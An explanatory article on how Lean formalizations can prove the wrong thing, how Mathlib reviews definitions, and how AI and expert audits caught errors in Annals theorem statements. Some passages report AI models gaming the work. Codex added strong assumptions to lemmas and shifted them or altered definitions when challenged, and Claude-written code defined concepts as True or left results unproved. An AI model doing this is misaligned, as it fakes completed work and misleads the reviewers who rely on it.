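# Auditing AI-written definitions and theorem statements in shared formal libraries

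## How a machine-checked proof can prove the wrong thing

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and the program confirms that each proof is complete or reports where it breaks. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Much of the mathematics written in Lean is in one shared library, Mathlib. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, puts it at over two million lines of curated code, covering most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate school. Naskrecki, in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, counts 134,678 definitions and 283,067 theorems in it as of July 2026.

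Lean cannot confirm that a definition matches what mathematicians mean by the word, or that a theorem's formal statement matches its title. Someone has to check this by reading the code, and auditing a formal library consists largely of such checks. A misformalization is a definition or statement that Lean accepts but that does not mean what its author presents it as meaning. The problem is older than AI, but AI has changed its scale. Language models now translate ordinary mathematical text into formal code, which is called autoformalization, and they write the definitions and statements as well as the proofs. Taylor mentions a colleague who had no experience of Lean before March 2026 and had produced several million lines of it by November.

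### Definition, statement and proof

A few lines of Lean show the parts that an auditor has to keep separate:

```
def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℕ, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, rfl⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by ring⟩
```

The first line is the definition of `IsEven`, under which a natural number n is even if n = 2k for some natural number k. The text from `theorem` to the second `:=` is the formal statement, which means "if a and b are even, so is a + b". The rest is the proof. It takes the k and m for which a = 2k and b = 2m, and uses k + m to show that a + b is even.

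Lean turns those proof instructions into one long explicit argument and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks whether the argument follows from the rules of Lean's logic. Naskrecki puts the kernel at a couple of thousand lines. Its small size matters because it rechecks the finished argument from scratch, so bugs in the language model that wrote the proof, or in the tools that helped it, can't let a bad proof through.

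Besides Lean's built-in rules, a proof can rely on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other, `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice, and `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. An author can also write the keyword `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof. Lean then compiles the file with a warning and treats the gap as one more axiom, `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so it reveals a `sorry` even in a lemma several files away.

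### A false Fermat's Last Theorem

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave a compact example of a wrong statement in November 2026, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard defined a Lean statement named `FermatsLastTheorem` with this content:

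```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n≥3 → a^n+b^n≠c^n
```

The statement compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Compiling a statement confirms only that it is well formed. For example, "7 is an even number" is well formed but false.

The repair is to exclude zero:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a≠0 → b≠0 → c≠0 → n≥3 → a^n+b^n≠c^n
```

Another way is to change the type of the variables. *Fermat's Last Theorem*, a file in Imperial College London's project to formalize the proof, states the theorem over ℕ+, the positive integers, and deduces it from Mathlib's version over ℕ. This deduction is a useful check on Mathlib's version, because a version that was too weak would not have yielded the traditional statement.

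This is the easiest kind of wrong statement to catch. Nobody can prove a false statement while the kernel works properly, so anyone who tries will get stuck, look again and notice the problem with zero. The error is more dangerous when someone uses the false statement as a hypothesis. Under Buzzard's first version, "if `FermatsLastTheorem`, then X" has a valid Lean proof for any X.

### Other ways to be wrong

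Most misformalizations do not block their own proofs. The main kinds, with the false statement included for comparison, are these:

- A false statement has a counterexample, as Buzzard's does at a = b = c = 0.
- A vacuous statement is true only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Naskrecki proves in Lean that every prime number equal to 4 is odd.
- A statement can be too weak. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a problem that asks for an inequality and for the cases of equality, where the Lean version has only the inequality.
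- A statement can concern a different object. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a repository of research problems stated in Lean, records a question about splitting a group into non-overlapping pieces that cover it. The first formal version used a library notion of "partition" under which the pieces only have to generate the group.
- A statement can hold only through a conventional value, the arbitrary output that a library assigns where mathematicians leave a function undefined. "Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is a theorem in Lean, because Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0.

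A finished proof rules out the first of these and none of the rest.

Such errors are common where people or models have written statements in bulk. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over roughly 10,000 problems from five benchmarks, which developers use to test AI provers, and from modified copies of those benchmarks. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or vacuous. These totals are not error rates, because copies of one problem can count several times. There could also be more errors than the checkers flagged. A program can search for a counterexample or for contradictory hypotheses, but it can't distinguish a statement that is merely too weak from any other true theorem unless it also has the original problem and can interpret it.

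*Formal Conjectures* counts 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed. In 252 of them, the informal text was accurate and explicit, but the formalizer mistranslated it. Another 23 came from conventions the text left unstated, and 16 came from the source itself.

Judging whether a formal statement is faulty can require working through the mathematics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list as a fault the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise about a map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The exercise is to show that some subspace U meets the null space of T only in 0 and has the whole range of T as its image. The Lean version omits the words "finite-dimensional", so it is more general than the textbook's statement, but it is still true. By the axiom of choice, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space can serve as U in any dimension. Ammanamanchi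 and colleagues are therefore mistaken in calling the omitted hypothesis necessary.

### Why 1/0 = 0, and when it matters

Newcomers tend to find conventional values alarming. Lean's division takes any two real numbers and must return a real number, so the library has to give 1/0 some value. The alternative is to require a proof that the divisor is nonzero every time anyone writes a fraction, which becomes tedious when fractions are nested. Many proof assistants therefore define x/0 as 0. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, points out that laws such as (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z then hold without conditions. Other laws still need one; for example, x/x = 1 requires x ≠ 0.

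The convention cannot produce a contradiction because Lean's cancellation law still requires a proof that the cancelled factor is nonzero. The schoolroom "proof" that 1 = 0 cancels a factor equal to zero, so it fails in Lean at that step. As Paulson argues, Lean-style division is at worst a slightly different operation from the usual one, defined by cases, and a theorem whose statement does not involve division is safe even if its proof uses division.

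So the convention is harmless inside proofs, and also in statements if the hypotheses exclude the exceptional input or the intended claim holds there anyway. It causes problems when the exceptional input determines whether the statement is true. Boldt (2025) remarked in the Lean community chat thread *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions* that a reader who sees a/b = 0 will conclude that a = 0 and will not think of b = 0.

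Similarly, Mathlib gives the integral of a non-integrable function the value 0. Boldt had come across a change-of-variables theorem that equates two integrals with no assumption on the function g inside them, and worried that one side might be 0 because the integral did not exist while the other happened to be 0. Sébastien Gouëzel replied that a neighbouring theorem in Mathlib proves that the integrand on one side is integrable exactly when the integrand on the other is. So the statement is fine, but a reader could not have known that from the statement alone.

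The thread also produced a near miss involving the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the places where the Riemann zeta function is zero. The function goes to infinity at 1 and has no value there, but Mathlib's version must have one, and the convention for 1/0 makes it (γ − log 4π)/2, about −0.98. If that value had been 0, a formal statement of the hypothesis that didn't exclude the point 1 would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Mathlib's statement does exclude it.

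### Wrong definitions

A wrong theorem statement misleads the people who rely on that theorem, but a wrong definition in a shared library changes the meaning of every theorem that mentions it, and the proof checker still accepts those theorems.

In the evenness example, if we change only the 2 in `IsEven` to a 4, the file still compiles with the same proof, because 4k + 4m = 4(k + m). The theorem's name and the text of its statement stay the same, but it is now about multiples of four. If the 4 had been there from the start and a hundred other files had built on it, each author would have found proofs that suited the definition as it stood. Someone would notice only when trying to prove a fact that holds under one definition but not the other, such as that 2 is even.

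*Formal Conjectures* gives real examples of this, before and after repair. One definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem beginning "if f has odd coefficients" would have been vacuously true. The repaired definition checks the coefficients only up to the degree.

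Another definition was meant to describe groups of polynomial growth, in which the number of elements within n steps of the identity stays below C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. But it also imposed the bound at n = 0, where the count is 1 (the identity itself) and C·0ᵈ is 0 for every positive d. As a result, the infinite groups the notion was invented for, such as the integers, all failed to meet the definition. The corrected version starts at n = 1.

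Language models produce a cruder form of this error. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems in Lean, has a category for files that define their central concept as `True`, a statement that always holds. A theorem concluding that some object satisfies this definition is then trivial, but its text looks normal because the fault is in the definition.

How many layers an auditor must read depends on the definition chain, meaning all the definitions on which a formal statement's meaning depends, directly or through other definitions. Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* has a short one, built in three steps:

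| Name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `FermatLastTheorem` | `FermatLastTheoremFor n` holds for every n ≥ 3 |
| `FermatLastTheoremFor n` | `FermatLastTheoremWith ℕ n` holds |
| `FermatLastTheoremWith R n` | aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all nonzero a, b and c in the number system R |

The word "nonzero", which Buzzard's version lacked, appears only in the bottom row, so someone who reads only the top definition cannot tell whether Mathlib has the true statement or the false one. These three rows rely on the definitions of ℕ, of powers and of the number systems that R may stand for, all of which Mathlib's reviewers have examined.

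Chains can be much longer. In November 2026, according to the Xena Project post, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depended on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib.

### Three questions about one proof

When someone says Lean has checked a theorem, it helps to ask separately whether the kernel is sound, whether the code proves this statement, and whether the statement means what its author claims, because the answers depend on different evidence.

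The soundness of a proof checker depends on its software. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Ramana Kumar had discovered. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get the kernel to accept a proof of False, from which any theorem follows. The usual defence is to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel, since the two are unlikely to share a bug. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

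Tools do most of the work of checking whether the code proves the given statement. `#print axioms` shows whether the proof depends on `sorry` or an extra axiom. For proofs from untrusted authors, the Lean Language Reference treats comparator as the gold standard. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and checks that it proves exactly the theorem stated in the trusted file.

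Neither kind of check tests whether a formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Naskrecki's theorem about the prime number 4 would still pass both a flawless kernel and comparator. The manual lists human error or misleading presentation in the trusted file among the problems that remain after every other check, and the first of Buzzard's four questions to ask of any Lean code is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. A mathematician who reads Lean can answer that in a minute for two lines about Fermat, but when the statement rests on thousands of lines of new definitions, possibly nobody has checked whether it matches.

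All the errors above look like accidents, but an author could also choose a misleading definition on purpose, and Lean would accept it too. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt honest if its author wants a valid proof and malicious if the code is written to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

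## How Mathlib's reviewers check definitions

People read definitions to catch mistakes before they are added to Mathlib. A contributor proposes new code by opening a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub, and other community members comment on it until a maintainer accepts it. Mathlib's maintainers call checking that definitions are correct "perhaps the most important function of review", and they look at the definitions in a pull request before its theorems.

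### From pull request to merge

One pull request from spring 2026 shows the steps. Its author kept meeting the expression √det(TᵀT), the factor by which a linear map T stretches volume. Mathlib had no name for it, so the author proposed a definition called `normDet`. If T sends each number x to the point (3x, 4x) in the plane, for example, it stretches a segment of length 1 to length 5, and √det(TᵀT) = √(3² + 4²) = 5.

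Programs check the code first. They compile the library with the change and reject any `sorry` or extra axiom. They also run linters, which search code for known kinds of mistake. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues counted more than fifty linters in *Growing Mathlib* (2025). Most enforce style or flag code that later versions are likely to break, but a few concern meaning. One warns about unused variables and hypotheses. A prototype warns about subtraction of natural numbers, which Lean defines so that 2 − 3 equals 0. Another linter requires every definition to have a written description, but a person has to check whether the description is accurate.

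Anyone may comment on a pull request. Mathlib's reviewers, a group of experienced contributors, can mark it as ready, but only maintainers can merge it. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), which includes a contributor's account of the process, puts the minimum at two maintainers. Under Mathlib's contribution guide, however, one maintainer's approval is enough, and that maintainer may be the first person to look at the code. Contributors can label simple changes "easy" to speed up their review, but the guide generally rules this out for a pull request that adds a definition, however short.

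By 13 May 2026, `normDet` had been in review for 42 days. A reviewer had marked it as ready, and it was waiting for a maintainer, according to Mathlib's *Maintainers page* (2026), a list of pull requests that need maintainers' attention.

### What reviewers ask

Reviewers want definitions to be general. Mathlib's manifolds can be infinite-dimensional, for example, although many textbooks allow only finite dimensions. One reason is that changing a definition later breaks the projects that depend on it. As a result, the Lean definition often looks different from the one a mathematician learned, so a reviewer has to work out whether the two agree in the familiar cases.

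A definition also has to fit what Mathlib already has. Mathlib's *Pull Request Review Guide* gives the example of newcomers who ask why the library has no vector spaces, when it has them under the more general name `Module`. Sometimes one word has two reasonable definitions. Two integers are coprime if they have no common factor, or equivalently if some integer combination of them equals 1. The two conditions differ for polynomials in two variables. The polynomials x and y have no common factor, but every combination of them is 0 at (0, 0), so none equals 1. Mathlib has both notions, as `IsRelPrime` and `IsCoprime`. When the contributor behind *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* submitted lemmas about `IsCoprime`, maintainers asked for matching ones about `IsRelPrime`.

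Reviewers expect a new definition to come with lemmas that use it. Mathlib's contributors call these lemmas the definition's API, a term from software. The lemmas make the definition usable, and they are also evidence that it means what its author intended. A lemma that provides such evidence is a test lemma. Ideally, the lemmas determine the definition completely.

Some lemmas test a definition much more than others. Suppose `normDet` were defined as det(TᵀT), without the square root. The identity map would still have factor 1, a map that flattens space would still have factor 0, and for maps from a space to itself, the factor of a composition would still be the product of the factors. All three lemmas could be proved even though the definition was wrong. The pull request has a stronger lemma, which equates the volume of a region's image with `normDet` times the volume of the region. The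 version without the square root fails this lemma for the map x ↦ (3x, 4x), where it gives 25 instead of 5. Only one number can satisfy the volume lemma for a given map, so a reviewer who trusts Mathlib's definition of volume can read that lemma and worry much less about the formula.

The review guide has no question specifically about edge cases such as zero or the empty set, so they are checked only if a reviewer chooses to try them or the lemmas happen to cover them.

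### Definitions per reviewer

Mathlib has few reviewers for its size. In October 2025, it had 116,000 definitions, 230,000 theorems and 53 reviewers, 26 of them maintainers (Rothgang, 2025, *Growing mathlib*). That is about 2,200 definitions per reviewer and 4,500 per maintainer. These ratios do not measure anyone's workload, because Lean generated many of the definitions automatically and contributors wrote the rest over eight years. But each reviewer knows only some areas of mathematics, so even fewer know the part of the library that a given definition belongs to.

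The library has grown faster than the team. Rothgang's earlier talk, *Scaling mathlib* (2025), listed 28 maintainers and 49 reviewers at the start of that year, and there were fewer maintainers by October. Naskrecki counted 134,678 definitions in July 2026, which is 16% above the October figure if the two counts used the same method. Divided among 53 people, that would be about 2,500 each. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted only what authors wrote themselves, and in November 2026 found 254,173 definitions, theorems and other declarations in 2.36 million lines.

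Mathlib had about 1,500 open pull requests in the summer of 2025, according to Baanen and colleagues, and just under 2,000 that September, according to its contribution guide. Some were waiting for their authors rather than for reviewers, but Rothgang told an audience in October that Mathlib had a review bottleneck. Rothgang counted 4,986 merged pull requests, and a reviewer had approved only a third of them before a maintainer took over.

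The contribution guide states that a first review will come within a few weeks. The Maintainers page of May 2026 listed 18 pull requests that had stalled after a reviewer approved them. Their total time in review ran from 4 to 69 days, with a median of about 40. Most pull requests probably move faster, since this list is meant to identify the slow ones.

### An AI drafts the definition of a reductive group

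In February 2026 several Mathlib contributors tried out AI on the definition of a reductive group, which the library lacked and Buzzard badly wanted. Reductive groups are central to the Langlands program, a large body of conjectures connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. The basic example of a reductive group is GLₙ, the group of all invertible n × n matrices.

Roughly, a group is reductive if its only connected normal subgroup made of unipotent elements is the trivial one. A matrix u is unipotent if some power of u − 1 is zero, where 1 is the identity matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) is unipotent, because subtracting the identity leaves a matrix whose square is zero. GLₙ is reductive, but the group of all matrices with rows (1, a) and (0, 1) is not, because it consists entirely of unipotent elements.

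In *AI Lean definitions*, a thread in the Lean community chat, Asher (2026) posted a file that Anthropic's model Claude had written. Buzzard replied that the definition was incorrect in characteristic p, if he had understood it. A field has characteristic p, for a prime p, if adding 1 to itself p times gives 0, as in arithmetic modulo p. The Langlands conjectures cover such fields, so Buzzard cannot use a definition that works only for fields like the rational or complex numbers. He had already warned that one common definition, in terms of representations of the group, fails over some fields of characteristic p.

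Kim Morrison, a Mathlib maintainer, then ran a cleaner experiment. Morrison gave Claude Buzzard's post on how to approach the definition and lecture notes by the mathematician Brian Conrad, and asked for a draft. Morrison saw that the draft was wrong but gave no hints, and only told Claude to get a second opinion from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Codex found two serious errors in the definition. The draft described a group through its ring of functions and looked for the group's elements inside that ring, where the candidates always commute. This made even GLₙ commutative, although matrix multiplication is not. The draft also looked for unipotent elements in the ring. An element g is unipotent if some power of g − 1 is zero, but the draft required that the ring have no nonzero element with a power equal to zero. The identity was therefore the only unipotent element, which made every group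 reductive. Codex also pointed out that Mathlib might already have some of the supporting material.

Claude rewrote the draft, and Buzzard read the new version. The pull request had grown to 12,000 lines, of which about 750 were Lean. `ReductiveGroup` added no condition to the definition of an algebraic group. `SemisimpleGroup`, which should be stricter than `ReductiveGroup`, added a condition called `radical_trivial` that was defined as `True`. After a review by a second AI and a rewrite, the definition still made every group reductive.

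A lemma that some group is *not* reductive, such as the group of matrices with rows (1, a) and (0, 1), would have shown that this definition was too broad. A lemma that GLₙ is reductive would not have, because it would have been trivially true. Reviewers should ask for examples as well as non-examples, because examples catch definitions that are too narrow, like the definition of polynomial growth in *Formal Conjectures* that excluded the integers.

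Matthew Ballard, another contributor, argued in the thread that nobody would get a useful definition from an AI without supplying tests, and asked Buzzard what theorem would convince him. Buzzard chose the classification of connected reductive groups over an algebraically closed field, which matches each group with a piece of combinatorial data. A proof of this theorem would be very convincing, but it would take far more work than writing the definition.

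Not every objection to the draft was right. Codex complained that Claude's condition for a connected group was too strong. Buzzard doubted the accompanying plan's condition for a smooth group, because two crossing lines satisfy it but are not smooth. He wondered whether the difference disappears for groups. It does, because multiplying by a group element can carry any point of a group to any other, so a group cannot have a crossing at some points but not at others. The same argument answers Codex's complaint, given the draft's other assumptions. The mathematics was sound, though Mathlib's reviewers would still want the plan to use the library's existing definition of smoothness. Buzzard judged the plan coherent overall, but he would have cut the parts that worked only in characteristic 0 or for a few familiar groups.

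### Errors in Mathlib's own definitions

People get definitions wrong too. In the *sloplib* discussion of AI-written libraries (Buzzard, 2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich mentioned that PNT+, a separate Lean project on the prime number theorem, labels the pull requests that fix human misformalizations. It is hard to find published cases of a Mathlib definition that passed review and later turned out to mean the wrong thing.

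The documented changes to definitions appear to have been made for ease of use or generality, not to correct mistakes. In a December 2025 discussion, Johannes Schmitt recalled an anecdote in which contributors changed a Mathlib definition because its quirks made it awkward to use, then had to repair many proofs by hand. In October 2025, Mathlib gained a definition of convergence in distribution, which describes random quantities whose probabilities approach those of a limit. According to *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026), the definition now allows the limit and each term of the sequence to be defined on separate probability spaces, and contributors have restated a standard theorem to match.

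This is only weak evidence that review works. Baanen and colleagues describe generalizations and refactors as exceedingly common in Mathlib, and the correction of a wrong definition could easily be mistaken for one of these. An error in a definition that few people use might also remain unnoticed.

Kontorovich passed on a more optimistic argument from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, that mathematics is robust. If a definition is wrong, the theorems that should follow from it will fail, and whoever is trying to prove them will go back and fix the definition. This argument holds better for definitions that are too broad than for ones that are too narrow. If the definition counts every group as reductive, a theorem about all reductive groups will often be false, and its author will get stuck. If the definition is too narrow, the same theorem becomes easier to prove, and nobody gets stuck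 until someone applies it to a group that the definition wrongly leaves out.

### The argument over AI contributions

Mathlib allows contributors to use AI, but they must name the tool, explain how they used it and be able to vouch for all the code. Pull requests with a substantial amount of AI-written code have a label, `LLM-generated`. The policy's wording dates from March 2026, when the maintainers judged that AI-written code fell short of their standards "by a large margin". Many reviewers go further and will not review a pull request unless its author is a human, partly because most contributors learned to write for Mathlib through review, so reviewing a person's code also trains someone who may later review other people's work.

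Two pull requests from May 2026 show the policy in use. The `normDet` contributor disclosed using AI to search for a name and draft some proofs, and then rewrote the code by hand. The other, a 151-line pull request, carried the `LLM-generated` label. An AI prover wrote the first proof, and the contributor refined it with Claude Code. That pull request received 58 comments, and a reviewer approved it.

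A case from that February helps explain reviewers' impatience. Paris (2026), in *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, offered the community material from 28,800 lines that a group of Claude agents had written. David Loeffler looked up one of the listed results, the Jacobi theta transformation. The code defined `JacobiThetaTransformation` as the statement of the result but did not prove it. The next definition, named after an identity of Fejér, reduced to `True`. Paris replied that the unproved statements were deliberate placeholders and that the code also contained 981 proved results. Johan Commelin, a maintainer speaking personally, answered that such code is so easy to generate that people don't owe it their time. Commelin argued that AI output looks polished whether or not it is, so its quality should be established in other projects before anyone considers it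 for Mathlib. Paris then said that contributing to Mathlib was not the aim, although the first post had offered to turn anything useful into small pull requests.

In late 2025, Morrison and Commelin drafted a proposal for merely-true, a separate library for AI-generated mathematics, but never launched it. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, reproduces the proposal. Identifiable people and companies would submit the mathematics, and a program would merge anything that compiled without `sorry` or new axioms, with no human review. If a new version of Lean broke a file, the maintainers would delete it and hope that someone's AI restored it. The library would give AI developers shared training data, and perhaps give mathematicians some usable results, without taking time from Mathlib's reviewers.

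The blogger liked the plan but expected companies to prefer private libraries, and worried that each upgrade would wipe out much of the shared one. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes a later archive that AI agents maintain. The worry about upgrades was reasonable, because 100 of the archive's 143 projects stopped compiling in a replay of one Lean upgrade. The agents could repair such breakage, so deletion was unnecessary.

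The bigger problem for an auditor is that merely-true, as its name suggests, would have guaranteed only that proofs were valid. A contributor could still have submitted the empty definition of a reductive group and any number of valid theorems about it. Lean Pool adds an AI review of definitions and statements, but Ilin did not measure how often those reviews were right.

In February 2026, Buzzard asked what would go wrong if someone copied Mathlib and let AI extend and maintain the copy. He argued that AI could not attack open problems in the Langlands program because nobody could state them in Lean. He guessed that about 1,000 definitions would be enough to state the big new theorems in every area of mathematics. Writing them would take at least several years at Mathlib's pace, and perhaps several months with AI. People would still check the important definitions, and he did not expect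 this to take long.

Others in the thread disagreed with that last point. Chris Henson reported spending significant effort on every definition that AI had contributed to. Rothgang said that finding the right definition is the hardest part of differential geometry formalization. Shreyas Srinivas had tried to get Codex to formalize a well-known theorem about distributed computing. Its first definitions were fine, but when the proofs became difficult, it added unreasonably strong assumptions to its lemmas. When Srinivas objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. So a definition that a person has checked needs checking again if the AI can still edit it. To avoid this, Martin Dvořák proposed letting AI add theorems about Mathlib's existing definitions but no public definitions of its own. That would protect the meaning of the theorems, but it would leave Buzzard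 without the definitions he wanted.

The AI models in these anecdotes are old, and large AI-written libraries now exist. Tau Ceti, a library written and reviewed by AI, had 6.5 million lines when Asher and Pellegrino measured it, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. The four AI-written libraries in their census marked 14 to 37% of declarations as private, which prevents other files from using them, compared with 1 to 4% in Mathlib and two other human-reviewed libraries. The share of private declarations is relevant to the fear that AI would write code that others cannot build on, but it is not evidence about whether the definitions are correct.

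Buzzard has suggested that Mathlib should become the canonical source for every definition in current mathematics. Chow (2025), in *Mathlib as a source of definitions*, saw the appeal. For instance, mathematicians normalize the Fourier transform in several incompatible ways, and agreeing on one would prevent mistakes. But Chow feared that Lean's oddities would end up determining what mathematical terms mean.

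James Hanson called the idea ridiculous, partly because definitions in active fields keep changing and Mathlib already departs from ordinary usage for technical reasons. Mathlib defines groups twice, once with multiplication and once with addition. It also has two versions of the dual of a Banach space, which analysts think of as one object with more than one topology.

Oliver Nash, a maintainer, defended having one main version of each definition. If a lemma has five assumptions and each can take two forms, the lemma has 32 versions, and the one a user needs will usually be missing. Mathlib sometimes keeps two definitions side by side, with proofs that connect them. Commelin thought changing the single definition and repairing everything that broke had kept the library coherent so far, but parallel definitions might become more common as it grows.

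## Fifty theorems from the Annals of Mathematics, reviewed by experts and then by AI

There is no published error rate for Mathlib's reviewers. The closest evidence comes from AnnalsChallenge, a set of 50 theorem statements that mathematicians wrote in Lean and reviewed before giving them to AI models to audit. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models found errors in 11 statements that had already passed the human review.

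### How the team chose and checked the statements

The *Annals* is one of the top journals in pure mathematics. It published 207 papers between 2020 and mid-2026, not counting retractions and corrections. The team, which includes Buzzard, read each paper, picked out its main result and rated how hard that result would be to state in Lean. A rating of 1 means Mathlib already has every definition the statement needs, while a 5 means that writing the definitions would be a major research project.

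| Difficulty | Papers | Stated in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 |

The ratings don't account for the difficulty of the proofs. Some of the theorems about finite groups are elementary to state, but their proofs use the classification of finite simple groups, whose own proof takes over ten thousand pages.

The team wrote the statements by hand over ten months. When Mathlib lacked a definition, they usually added it to Mathlib, and in rare cases wrote it in the project's own files. They then reviewed every statement in depth, looking for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses, misreadings of the paper and other differences from it. If a paper was unclear, they asked its authors. The problems they found included a paper that defined a constant as the least real number in a set with no least element, when the author meant the greatest,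 and another that left out the assumption that two sets are measurable.

Claude Fable 5 then audited each file, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and then Claude Fable 5 again. The team gave each model the published paper and the Lean file, and asked it to look for subtle errors in the theorem statement and the definitions it relies on. The team also suggested testing the definitions on special cases and trying to prove or disprove special cases of the theorem.

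They also told the models not to attempt the paper's own proof, but to pursue any simpler proof or disproof they could find. A disproof shows the Lean statement is false. A simpler proof is nearly as informative, because if a result that took a long *Annals* paper to prove has a one-page proof in Lean, the Lean version is probably vacuous or much too weak. The models saved their suggested changes on a separate branch of the code, and people decided what to do about each one.

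### What the audits found

For 32 papers, the audits found no mathematically significant issue. For 7, they found that the theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For the other 11, they found mistakes in the team's own Lean code. The team fixed all of these before releasing the statements.

One of the missing assumptions is in a 2021 paper by Frankston, Kahn, Narayanan and Park about random subsets. Take a finite set X and pick each element independently with probability p. Let F be a family of subsets of X such that adding elements to a member of F always gives another member. As p grows, the random subset becomes more likely to belong to F, and the threshold p_c(F) is the value of p at which this probability is one half. The theorem bounds the threshold:

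p_c(F) ≤ K · q(F) · log ℓ(F)

Here K is the same constant for every family F, q(F) is another quantity calculated from F, and ℓ(F) is the size of the largest minimal member of F. A member is minimal if removing any of its elements leaves a set that is not in F.

Let X have two elements, and let F contain every subset except the empty one. The minimal members are the two single-element sets, so ℓ(F) = 1. Since log 1 = 0, the right-hand side is 0. But the random subset is empty with probability (1 − p)², which equals one half when p is about 0.29, so the theorem would imply that 0.29 ≤ 0. Assuming that ℓ(F) is at least 2 fixes the statement.

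An expert reading the paper would supply this assumption without noticing, but a Lean statement without it is false. The team's list includes similar slips. The theorem of Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao on Marton's conjecture requires a set A to be nonempty, because the theorem gives a subgroup no larger than A, and every subgroup has at least one element. Bhargava's theorem on the Galois groups of random polynomials of degree n requires n to be at least 3.

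It is debatable whether these seven papers should count against the human reviewers. The Lean statements had probably copied the gaps, in which case 18 of the 50 statements (36%) needed correction after review. The other 11 are the cleaner measure because their mistakes were in the formalization.

### What 11 out of 50 measures

Eleven of the 50 statements (22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 35%) still had a known error after expert review. Calculating the share of errors that the reviewers missed would also require the number they caught, which Browning and colleagues do not give.

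The 22% is a lower bound. An error counts towards it only if a model found the error and a person agreed, so any error that both the reviewers and the models missed is still in the dataset. The team reported in October that nobody had found another misformalization since the release. By then, outside teams had submitted accepted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 statements to LeanEval, a public leaderboard. Those 40 statements are therefore true, but some could be weaker than the published theorems.

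The overlap between audits could give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. If, for example, Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol had each found 8 errors, 5 of them the same, they would have found 11 in all. GPT-5.6 Sol would have caught five-eighths of the errors Claude found. If it caught the same fraction of all errors, there would be about 13 in total, so about two would remain. The team did not publish which audit found which error, so outsiders can't do this calculation. The estimate would also be too low if the two models tend to overlook the same errors.

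The 50 statements are also not a random sample. The team started with the easiest, and 47 of the 50 have a rating of 1 or 2. They stated theorems from 40% of the papers the *Annals* lists under number theory, but from none of those it lists under Lie groups. The confidence interval accounts for chance but not for this selection. Harder statements need more new definitions, so their error rate is probably higher. Browning and colleagues suggest stating more theorems with definitions from the AI-written library Tau Ceti, but add that every such definition would still need careful review.

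The result also concerns statements that people wrote in good faith. AI-written statements could have a higher or lower error rate, and someone who wanted to mislead reviewers would choose the kind of error they overlook.

Still, 22% is not unusual for a human-written collection. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the statements in miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. The *Annals* statements are much more advanced than either, and were reviewed more carefully than most benchmarks are. Formal Conjectures had merged 511 fixes by October 2026, when it held 3,604 statements.

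### Experiments on human reviewers

The AnnalsChallenge team did not know in advance which statements were wrong. Researchers in a controlled experiment do, so they can measure how many errors people catch. The closest such experiments use software specifications instead of Lean theorems.

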